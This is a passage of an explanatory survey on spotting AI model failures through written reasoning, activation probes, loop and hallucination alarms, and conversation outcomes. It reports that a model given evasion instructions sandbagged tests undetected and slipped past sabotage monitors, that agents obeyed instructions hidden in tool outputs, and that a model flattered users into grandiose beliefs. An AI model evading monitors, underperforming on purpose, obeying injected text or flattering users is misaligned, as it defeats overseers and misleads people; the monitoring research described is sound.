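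A model's reasoning can also fail to reveal an error even when it leaves nothing out. If the model has learned a false date from its training text, it may repeat that date in both its reasoning and its answer, with no sign of doubt in either.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage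 tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with significantly lower scores across most output lengths.

OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. A model that makes an ordinary mistake isn't trying to hide anything, so the decrease may matter less for false birthdays than for sabotage.

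OpenAI also reports that, in simulated coding work for its employees, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader identified misconduct by reading the model's reasoning, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the decrease could come from misconduct that the grader missed. Astra also did better on tests that check actions directly, so missed misconduct is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

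### Cost, access and misses

| Sign | Extra work | Access needed | Characteristic misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | Falsehoods in predictable wording |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text | Errors the model states with high confidence |
| P(True) | One more query | Probability of "True" | Errors the model also endorses when asked |
| Agreement across samples | Several more replies, plus comparisons | Text | Falsehoods repeated every time |
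| Semantic entropy | Several more replies, plus grouping | Text; probabilities for the full version | Falsehoods repeated every time |
| Written reasoning | A second model to read it | The reasoning text | Causes that the reasoning omits |

These methods differ widely in how much computation they need. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, the classifier based on token probabilities added about two milliseconds per reply, while SelfCheckGPT needed ten more runs of a 70-billion-weight model. Semantic entropy also requires grouping the answers. If the ten birthday answers arrive in order, with the six that agree first, grouping them takes 12 comparisons, each of which may need two entailment checks. Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often takes more computation than scoring it.

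Since the signs miss different errors, combining them should help. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 features, including semantic entropy, the consistency of the model's reasoning, and whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Its best run had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for the best stand-in for SelfCheckGPT. These figures come from the developers' own benchmark, and choosing the best run favors their method. A larger set of features could still miss a falsehood that the model repeats under every wording and supports with consistent reasoning.

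## Can a model's internal activity warn of a failure before it begins?

Calculating semantic entropy requires several finished replies, and by then the user may have read the first one. Activations are available sooner, because the network computes them for every token of the request and then of the reply. A probe can therefore give a score before the reply begins and a new score with each token. A high score helps to prevent a failure only if it comes before the failure begins, and most studies of probes don't check this.

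### How a probe learns

A linear probe reads the activations at one token in one layer, a list h of several thousand numbers, and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w holds the learned weights, and b is a constant added to the weighted sum before σ turns it into a probability. For example, if a layer has just two activations, h = (2, −1), and the probe has weights w = (0.5, −1) and b = −1, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The probe then estimates the probability of failure as σ(1), or about 0.73.

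To train a probe, researchers run the model on many requests, save the activations, and label each case y = 1 for a failure or y = 0 for a sound reply. An algorithm then adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the reply in the toy example failed, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if it was sound. Each training step changes every weight by a small multiple of (y − p) times the matching activation. After a failure, the first weight rises and the second falls, so the same activations would get a slightly higher score next time.

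A linear probe's weights define a direction in the activations, as persona vectors do, but training picks the direction that best separates the two labels. The probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

### Before the first token

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tried to predict a model's behavior from the request alone. Their probe uses the activity at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the request. In one example, the model must give an explanation before answering whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit bone or resorb it. Its explanation begins with "Osteoclasts", which fits either answer. On many questions of this kind, the probe could predict the model's final choice before the explanation began.

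They then tested behaviors that a developer might want a warning about. In the abstention tests, the model discusses a question and then either answers it or declines because the question has no answer. In the format tests, it has to reply with exactly three bullet points, or in JSON (a structured data format) with certain fields. Some requests give the probe little information, and the researchers wanted it to make no prediction in those cases. They used conformal prediction, a method for attaching a guaranteed error rate to a classifier.

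Suppose researchers hold back 99 labelled cases and score each one as 1 minus the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label, so worse estimates score higher. They use the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new case, they score each possible label the same way and keep those that score no higher than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The labels they keep will therefore include the correct one at least 90% of the time, however bad the probe is. With a bad probe, though, they will often keep both "will answer" and "will decline", which doesn't predict what the model will do.

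Ashok and May use a different rule in their experiments. They set the cutoff at the lowest confidence above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on the held-back cases were right. Below the cutoff, the probe makes no prediction and the model simply replies. They describe the error as provably bounded, but the theorem doesn't cover this rule, so the 90% is better understood as a target. The theorem guarantees the correct label in 90% of all cases, which is impossible if the probe makes no prediction in most of them. Results on a finite sample can also overstate the probe's accuracy. If only 20 held-back cases lie above the cutoff, a probe that is right 75% of the time still has a 9% chance of getting at least 18 of them right, and trying many cutoffs makes such a lucky result more likely.

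The probes met the target on abstention. They made predictions for just over 15% of the questions in one dataset and 44% in another, and more than 90% of these predictions were right. For refusals of malicious requests, they made predictions in 83% of cases. JSON errors were harder to predict. The probe made no predictions on one of three datasets, and on the other two it made them for as few as 8% of requests, with accuracy as low as 84%. These accuracies count predictions of success as well as failure, so they don't show how many of the format errors the probe predicted.

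Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, but the probes did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a probe can't find knowledge the model doesn't have. Whether a model will decline a request or break a format depends on how it processes the request, but whether its answer is true also depends on the world.

### Invented names and dates

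More information is available once the model starts writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token. They chose these entities because each occupies specific tokens, whereas a claim may be spread over a whole sentence.

The researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and published sources. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. Claude labelled an entity a hallucination if the evidence didn't support it, or if there was too little evidence to decide. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the procedure found 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of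 the entities they had left unchanged.

In a phrase such as "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last digits. Training the probe to give every token in the phrase a high score would train it to treat the word "born" as a sign of error. The researchers therefore began with a loss for each token and gradually replaced it with a loss on the highest score in the phrase. This second loss trains the probe to give at least one token in a false phrase a high score and every token in a correct phrase a low score.

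A second version of the probe includes low-rank adapters, which are small trained additions to the network's weights that make the signal easier to read. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B and, in brackets, the share of failures caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, which contains medical questions, or on the MATH problems.

| Sign | Long factual answers | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
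|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 (30%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.81 (50%) | 0.78 (43%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.79 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.86 (69%) |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. Claude labelled both the training and test data for the long answers, so the long-answer scores partly measure how well the probes reproduce Claude's labels.

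The result on MATH is more surprising, because a wrong solution need not contain an invented entity. It suggests that the probes picked up a broader sign of error. Ashok and May's probe failed to predict wrong answers, but it used only the request, while this one takes the highest score from the whole written solution.

A false-alarm rate of 10% per entity is high for a long answer. If an answer names twenty real people and places, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming independent errors. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. The probes also have little information to use when the entities are real but the relation between them is false, such as when a real architect is credited with designing someone else's station.

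These probes detect false entities quickly, but the study doesn't show that they can warn of them in advance. The probes score each token after the model has produced it, and training pushes the highest score towards the digits that make a year wrong. To give an early warning, the score would have to rise before the model wrote the year.

### Warning of a repetition loop

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can warn of repetition loops before they begin in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. Their protocol, PREWARN, sets a monitor's threshold in advance and then records whether its first alarm comes before or after the loop starts.

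They took ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models: Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning, and replies were limited to 4,096 tokens. A reply counted as a failure if it fell into a loop that lasted until this limit. Claude Sonnet 5 read the replies that had reached the limit and quoted the place where each loop began. Four reviewers then checked every such reply in the test data, with one reviewer per reply. They confirmed 97 to 99% of the loops Claude had identified, but changed where the loop began in 26% of the confirmed cases for Apertus, 8% for Llama and 13% for Mistral.

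The onset is the first token of the first round of the loop, before anything has repeated. This is a strict standard, because the same alarms would appear earlier relative to the onset if it were set at the start of the second round.

The researchers trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. On separate validation data, they set each threshold to the lowest value at which no more than 5% of healthy replies triggered an alarm at any point. A "frozen" probe reads the model's ordinary activations. An "adapted" probe also has low-rank adapters. These must not alter the reply, so the probe needs a second run through part of the network.

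They compared the probes with simple rules. The length rule raises an alarm only on the last token of a reply that reaches the limit. Another rule measures how many recent token sequences repeat earlier ones. They also calculated results for randomly placed alarms as a chance baseline. The last three columns of the table give the share of flagged loops whose first alarm came before the onset.

| Monitor | AUROC | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
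|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.88–0.90 | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Length rule | 0.999–1.000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated sequences | 0.98–1.00 | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Frozen probe | 0.99–1.00 | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe, same layer | 0.99–1.00 | 70% | 66% | 31% |

The frozen probes flagged at least 99% of the loops. On Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm came 172 and 137 tokens before the loop began, which would leave time to stop the reply. On Mistral, it came 108 tokens after the loop began. The Apertus and Llama probes also flagged tokens about three times as often in the last 256 tokens before the loop as they did earlier in the same replies. The Mistral probe showed no such rise.

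Even the good results come with many false alarms, because loops are rare. The Apertus test had 116 loops among roughly 3,600 replies. At the measured false-alarm rate of 5.6%, the frozen probe would stop about 200 replies without loops to catch about 76 loops before they began. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 43% for Apertus, 18% for Llama and 8% for Mistral, and the median alarm came after the onset for all three models.

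### Why length gets a nearly perfect score

The length rule flags a reply when it reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its AUROC is as good as any probe's, but it can't warn of a failure because it flags a looping reply only at the last token, typically more than 3,000 tokens after the onset. The AUROC is high because every looping reply reaches the limit by definition, and hardly any healthy reply does. If all failures and a share f of the healthy replies score 1, and the rest score 0, ties count half and the AUROC is 1 − f/2. For Apertus, f was about 0.2%, which gives 0.999.

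Length also explains why random alarms reach an AUROC of about 0.89. The AUROC in this study uses the highest token score in each reply, and a longer reply has more chances to produce a high one. If every token gets a random score, the highest score across a looping reply of 4,096 tokens and a healthy one of 500 is equally likely to fall on any of the 4,596 tokens. The probability that it falls in the looping reply is therefore 4,096/4,596, or about 0.89.

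De Negri and colleagues demonstrated the problem by altering the scores of three Apertus probes. The first alarm came before the onset in only 1 to 2% of loops when they kept the highest score in each reply and set the rest to the minimum, but in 95 to 96% when they shuffled the scores within each reply. The AUROC was the same in both cases because neither change affects the highest score.

A developer who picks a probe by its AUROC may pick one that is poor at flagging failures before they begin. Among the probes for layer 15 of Apertus, the one with the best validation AUROC flagged less than a third as many tokens just before the failure began as the adapted probe did.

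### The timing of other alarms

A detector usually has less time to warn of a false statement than of a loop. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. Its detectors use features of the text and token probabilities instead of activations, but they have the same timing problem as detectors that use activations.

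One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(Xₜ) / p₀(Xₜ)))

Here Xₜ stands for the features of token t, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of those features in hallucinated and faithful text. Tokens more typical of hallucinated text raise the total, others lower it, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Itkin estimates that a hallucinated token adds 3.5 units of evidence on average. To limit false alarms to one per 100 tokens, the threshold has to be about ln 100, or 4.6. The shortest possible average delay is therefore about 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. This is only a rough minimum, because the calculation treats the tokens as independent.

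His fastest detector, a small recurrent network, took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24% of the onsets. The hallucinated passages in his data had an average length of about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm would come around the time the false passage ended. A detector that scored each token separately took 17.9 tokens but caught 40%. (The paper's abstract says that every detector caught under a third.)

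One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far more than the loop study allowed. The replies averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of the sound replies would raise at least one. Itkin suggests activations might separate true from false text better, but he did not test them.

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained StreamGuard, a separate language model that reads a reply as it appears and estimates how harmful the rest will be. To create its training targets, they cut replies off partway, had four models write four continuations each, and averaged the harm scores that a safety classifier gave to the results. If 12 of the 16 continuations were clearly harmful and the rest harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the text so far contained nothing harmful.

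On 813 unsafe replies, the largest version raised an alarm on time in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for a system that checks for harm already present. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so an alarm in the middle of that sentence counted as much as one before it. In 91% of the examples, the first unsafe sentence was also the first sentence of the reply, which left little room for an early warning. The method may well forecast harm, but this result doesn't show how often it does so before the harm begins.

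### Choosing a threshold

A probe with a good AUROC can still miss every failure at the threshold its users need. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict when an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, would obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

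This can happen if, for example, 8% of sound cases score above every failure and the rest score below every failure. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of sound cases falls within that top 8%, so it catches no failures. Gao's probe had a further difficulty because each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the limit. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate on single attempts would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of sets of ten independent safe attempts.

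Setting a reliable alarm threshold also requires enough sound cases. The most cautious choice is the highest score among m sound cases, so that none of them raises an alarm, but if m is small, new sound cases may still raise alarms often. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, m has to be at least 59, and for a rate of 1% it has to be at least 299. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 sound cases, too few even for a rate of 10%, so Gao set no threshold for it.

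Unlike Ashok and May's cutoff, this calculation gives a real guarantee, but only if new cases come from the same source. In the agent tests, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 19 to 20% on the test data.

### A cause or a by-product

A probe finds a correlation between a model's activations and a label, so it may be detecting the cause of a failure, an early stage of the failure, or something that tends to accompany it.

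De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in their loop study may partly rely on position in the reply. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start at a point where most healthy replies have already ended, so a probe could do fairly well by tracking the reply's length. The probes also flagged more tokens in healthy replies as these grew longer. But length can't be the whole signal for Apertus, because its adapted probes flagged more tokens long before a loop than they did at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy replies.

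The subject of the prompt is harder to rule out as an explanation. If some mathematics problems nearly always lead to loops, a probe could raise an early alarm by detecting the problem rather than any sign of the loop. Since each prompt has ten replies, the researchers could compare looping and healthy replies to the same prompt at the same position. A probe that still separated them would be responding to something other than subject or length.

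To test whether a probe's direction causes a failure, researchers would have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the failure became more or less common. Experiments of this kind support a causal role for the known-entity features, since adding a signal of familiarity made Claude 3.5 Haiku hallucinate. De Negri and colleagues leave interventions to future work. Obeso and colleagues used their scores to stop a reply, which doesn't test whether the direction causes the error.

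Gao points out that a network computes its activations from the text so far, so they contain no information about the outcome that isn't already in that text. A probe is still useful in practice because the network has already made some of that information easy to extract. But a probe can't predict a loop that begins only because sampling picked an unlucky token.

A monitor can work by detecting a by-product of a failure instead of its cause, as long as the by-product continues to accompany the failure. But a probe that relies on length may wrongly flag a sound reply to someone who asked for a 3,000-word report.

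### New topics and new models

De Negri and colleagues tested the probes on competitive programming and medical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data. The frozen probes still flagged nearly every loop, but the share of first alarms that came before the loop began fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. For Apertus it was 46%, based on only 24 loops.

Part of the drop may come from the thresholds. On the new material, only about 0.3% of healthy replies triggered an alarm, far below the 5% limit, so lower thresholds would have given earlier alarms. Choosing them would require a sample of healthy replies from each new subject. Adapters helped in some cases, but unpredictably. An adapted probe for Llama warned before 95% of the programming loops but only 2% of the medical ones.

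Other probes transferred better, though on easier tasks. Ashok and May trained probes to predict a model's final answer, then used them on unfamiliar datasets. Skipping the written explanation whenever the probe was confident reduced accuracy by only 2.3% on average. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than those trained on long ones, which is a drawback because short answers are much cheaper to label.

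A new model usually needs a new probe, since the same position in the list of activations means something different in another network. The best layer to probe also varies. The frozen loop probes worked best at layer 15 in Apertus and Llama but at layer 5 in Mistral, although all three have 32 layers. People outside the company that runs a closed model can't train a probe on it.

The labelled data can often be reused for another model, however. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, and it did about as well as one trained on Mistral's own answers. They also had one model read another's finished answers and applied the reading model's probe. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked its own model's answers. A closed model could therefore be checked by running a second model on its answers. The result also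 suggests that the probes respond largely to something in the text that other models can detect, and much less to uncertainty specific to the model that wrote it. The method worked less well when the writer was a larger model, perhaps because a small model can't distinguish obscure facts from fabrications.

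## Can the course of a conversation and the user's reactions reveal a failure?

A probe needs a model's activations, and companies rarely let outsiders see them. The text of a conversation is easier to get, and it includes the user's messages. A monitor can search it for complaints, repeated requests or sudden changes of subject.

Researchers were already using the course of a conversation to detect failures in the simpler chat systems of the 2010s. In the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, which Ryuichiro Higashinaka and others began in 2015, programs read a conversation up to one of the system's messages and judged whether that message made it hard for the person to continue. Human annotators labelled each message as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or no breakdown. They often disagreed, so the organizers also scored programs on how closely their output matched the proportions of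 each label. In an invented example where 12 of 30 annotators saw a breakdown, 9 a possible one and 9 none, the ideal output would be 40%, 30% and 30%.

These programs judged a message only after the system had sent it. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods find problems in a conversation but don't determine when to raise an alarm before it ends. A fluent reply can also be wrong without making the conversation hard to continue.

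### Failures that draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures that users don't openly object to. They took 196,704 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and set aside those in which ChatGPT had refused at once. That left 168,563. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each one and attached tags from a list of 28, such as "repetition" or "user frustration". (The model identifier in the paper is actually that of Claude Sonnet 4.)

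Claude tagged 18% of the conversations as failing to do what the user had asked. Only 22% of these failures came with an overt sign of trouble, such as a complaint or a correction. Potts and Sudhof call the other 78% invisible.

Much of that 78% comes from conversations in which the user sent only one message, which can't contain a complaint about the reply. These conversations made up 63.5% of the sample. Among failures in longer conversations, 54.7% were invisible. If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, the 78% and 54.7% figures imply that about half of all failures came from such conversations. The 54.7% figure is the better guide to how many failures a monitor would miss by watching for complaints, since it covers only users who sent another message after a reply.

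The invisible failures fall into eight overlapping patterns. In the most common, the model answers a related but different request. The paper calls this "drift", but it is unrelated to persona drift and can happen in a single reply. The next most common is a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence and the user accepts. The third is a leftover category of failures for which Claude found no other sign. In the rest, the model misunderstands or quietly ignores an instruction, repeats itself, contradicts itself or only partly recovers, or the user simply leaves.

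In one conversation, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. It then gave Baltimore's total as 348 homicides and, when the user asked about Chicago, gave 492. It named Chicago only after the user asked which city had the most homicides. The user never objected, but a program could have caught this failure without access to crime statistics, because ChatGPT's own numbers contradict its first answer.

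Visible failures were unusually common in software development. Code often breaks when someone runs it, and programmers tend to tell the chatbot when it does. In creative writing and interface design, replies that answered a different request were unusually common. A low rate of complaints in a field may therefore mean only that users can't easily notice mistakes.

No user confirmed any of these labels. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations and judged the labels good, but they read Claude's analysis alongside the conversations, which makes agreement more likely. They also had two other models label 2,000 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 found much the same mix of patterns, while GPT-5.2 put far more failures in the leftover category.

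The conversations are also old, and came mostly from GPT-4. To find out whether better models would fail in the same ways, the researchers gave 1,044 of the failed conversations to Claude Opus 4.6. It attributed 91% of the failures at least partly to how the model behaved in the exchange rather than to its capabilities. In 79% of them, the model produced an answer when it could have asked for clarification. Opus also judged whether each problem would persist with a much more capable model, and answered "probably yes" for 90% and "definitely yes" for 4%. The paper's claim that 94% of such failures would persist is therefore one model's forecast. Potts and Sudhof say that applying the same analysis to newer conversations would test the claim directly.

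One of their own examples gives some reason for doubt. A teacher asked for 75 words of directions for the first meeting of a staff group. The model wrote generic directions without asking about the grade or subject and exceeded the word limit. Opus classified this as a purely behavioral failure that a more capable model would probably repeat. Newer models may well still not ask, but GPT-5 nearly always kept to word limits in the tests of reworded instructions.

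### Friction and approval

Users also push back in conversations that end well. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found friction in roughly half of 249,834 conversations with Claude. They report that the friction was often productive and that users often took active steps to recover from it.

Suppose someone asks for a cover letter, says the draft is too formal, and then remembers to mention that they speak Spanish. The third draft is just right. The extra effort the user had to put in is friction, but the conversation isn't a failure when judged by the user's goal. Anthropic (2026), which supplied the data, explains that seeing an attempt helps people notice where their request was unclear and refine it. A monitor that treated all friction as failure would flag half of all conversations, including many that end well.

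The exact share of conversations with friction depends on how the researchers worded their questions. To protect users' privacy, the Stanford team never saw the conversations, which date from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the team received only categories and totals. They could test their questions on WildChat first, but Anthropic says that some questions in its pilot program worked there and then produced misleading categories on Claude's data. The results may also miss rare problems because, according to Anthropic's appendix, the system drops any category with too few conversations or accounts.

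If users are happiest with the replies that harm them, their approval is a worse guide to failure than friction in the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that could undermine people's ability to judge and act for themselves. In some, Claude used emphatic flattery to confirm that a user was being persecuted or had a grandiose identity. In others, it passed definitive moral judgment on someone outside the conversation, or wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate was substantially higher for subjects such as relationships.

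Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential for this kind of harm. The study judged that potential from the text and did not track what happened to users afterwards. However, according to Anthropic's summary, users tended to rate these exchanges poorly when they appeared to have acted on what Claude had told them. Ratings collected right after the reply would not capture this regret. If a developer used high ratings to label conversations as sound, a monitor trained on those labels would learn to miss some of the conversations it was meant to flag.

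### Predicting the outcome from part of a conversation

Outcomes that someone can check, such as whether a customer's problem was solved or an appointment was booked, are safer labels than ratings. Baidya and colleagues trained a monitor on outcomes to predict, turn by turn, whether a conversation would end in failure.

The data came from five collections. Three contain dialogues from customer support, appointment booking, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to a charity. The other two contain records of AI agents using apps in AppWorld and acting in a text-based simulated environment in ALFWorld. Failure means something different in each collection. In the charity dialogues, it means the persuader did not get a donation, which the other person may consider a good outcome.

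The first question is where the evidence of failure appears. Three language models read each failed case to the end and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Only 5 to 11% of turns had an average rating of at least 4, and the first of these came, on average, 59 to 84% of the way through. People who rated 50 cases found the same pattern.

The early turns may still contain useful clues. The raters knew how each case had ended, and a turn in which the customer gives up is relevant but doesn't help predict that the customer will give up. Baidya and colleagues therefore treated the ratings as a description and didn't train on them.

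They start with a predictor trained on partial conversations, each labeled with the conversation's final outcome. If a booking fails at the twelfth turn, the greeting at the first turn becomes a training example of failure, even though the same greeting also opens successful bookings. This is a valid way to estimate the chance of failure, but it doesn't identify the few turns that matter.

The second predictor addresses this with multiple instance learning, which learns about individual items from a label that applies only to the whole group. It gives each turn k a risk score sₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight πₖ, with the weights summing to one. The prediction for the whole conversation is

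r = Σ πₖ sₖ

Suppose four turns have risk scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10. Then r = 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.72 + 0.03, or about 0.77, and nearly all of it comes from the third turn. Training adjusts the scores and weights until r fits the known outcomes, so turns that distinguish failures from successes tend to receive larger weights.

The weights depend on the complete conversation, which a live monitor doesn't have, so another small network estimates each turn's weight from the text up to that turn. The monitor multiplies the estimated weight by the risk score, keeps the largest products so far, and combines them with the first predictor's estimate into a single probability of failure.

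The combination is a compromise between accuracy and speed. On customer support, the evidence from individual turns alone had a best accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 81.3% for the combination and 69.5% for the first predictor. But that evidence arrived late, so the combination did better when delay was penalized.

### When to raise the alarm

After each turn, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for more evidence. Waiting usually makes the prediction more accurate but leaves less time to do anything about it. Baidya and colleagues express this as a quantity for the stopping rule to maximize:

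average of [α × reward for a correct prediction − (1 − α) × cost of delay]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters compared with speed. Suppose a correct prediction scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the penalty for delay is the fraction of the conversation that has passed. Accuracy is multiplied by α and the penalty by 1 − α. In an invented example, predictions made 30% of the way through are right 70% of the time, and those made 80% of the way through are right 85% of the time. At α = 0.5, the early predictions score 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 on average and the late ones 0.425 − 0.40 = 0.025, so it is better to predict early. At α = 0.9, the averages are 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60 and 0.765 − 0.08 = 0.685, so it is better to wait.

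The simplest stopping rule raises an alarm when the probability of failure crosses a threshold. The researchers also trained a network that uses the conversation so far, the evidence from individual turns and α. They first trained it to imitate the threshold rule, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A developer can change α to get earlier or more cautious alarms without retraining the network.

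The last three columns of the table give the best accuracy of each version, however late its predictions came. The first two use a simple threshold, and the third uses the combined predictor with the trained stopping rule.

| Collection | Turns with strong evidence | Position of the first | First predictor | Combined predictor | Trained stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% | 69.5% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
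| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% | 68.9% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Charity persuasion | 9.0% | 59% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 77.5% |
| AppWorld | 11.3% | 63% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| ALFWorld | 9.5% | 69% | 92.5% | 94.6% | 94.3% |

The trained rule offered the best overall trade-off between accuracy and delay in all five collections. The next closest method in accuracy was usually a large commercial model that estimated the chance of failure after every turn. The commercial model was more accurate on ALFWorld (96.6%) and nearly equal on customer support (87.2%). It also needs no past conversations for training. But when the commercial model was GPT-5.2, each estimate cost one to three cents and took about three to four seconds, while the small monitor cost less than a thousandth as much and took about a tenth of a second or less.

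These accuracies are probably a little too high, because each is the best result from many settings, and a developer has to choose a setting in advance. Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed failures and false alarms. If only 5% of conversations fail, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.

The study counts an alarm as early if it comes before the conversation ends, even if the failure has already begun. The researchers didn't test whether acting on an alarm, for example by having a person take over, would have rescued the conversation.

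### How long a correct answer survives

The onset of a failure is easier to identify when a model first answers correctly and then gives up that answer under questioning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied this in *Time-to-Inconsistency* using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown.

In one study, nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 700 questions. When the first answer was correct, up to eight follow-up messages challenged it. The paper calls these messages adversarial attacks, but an ordinary doubtful user could have written most of them. They include "Are you sure?", a claim that most people disagree, and a polite suggestion of a wrong answer. The study measures how many rounds pass before the first incorrect reply. In some conversations the model is still correct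 after all eight rounds, so it is unknown how long the correct answer would have lasted. Survival analysis can include these conversations, and leaving them out would make the models look less steady than they are.

The central quantity is the hazard h(t), the probability that the model gives in at round t if it has held out until then. The probability of holding out beyond round t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

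If the hazards in the first three rounds are 10%, 20% and 25%, then S(3) = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54.

Li and colleagues compared several ways to predict survival from the model, the subject, the difficulty of the question and the wording of the messages. In a Cox model, each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor in every round, while in an accelerated failure time model it stretches or shrinks the time until failure. The accelerated failure time models fitted better, with an average error score of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models. The best of them also correctly predicted which conversation would fail first in 87.4% of comparable pairs. Some of that accuracy may come from knowing which model was answering, because the test pools nine models and some may give in sooner than others.

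The feature with the strongest effect was an abrupt change between one user message and the next. The researchers measured it as one minus the cosine similarity of the two messages' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). For GPT-4o, such a change multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 in one statistical model, and cut the expected time to failure to about 15% of its original length in another. It's hard to say what this means for ordinary conversations because the messages came from only eight templates. A large change may mostly indicate which template came next, and some templates put more pressure on the model than others.

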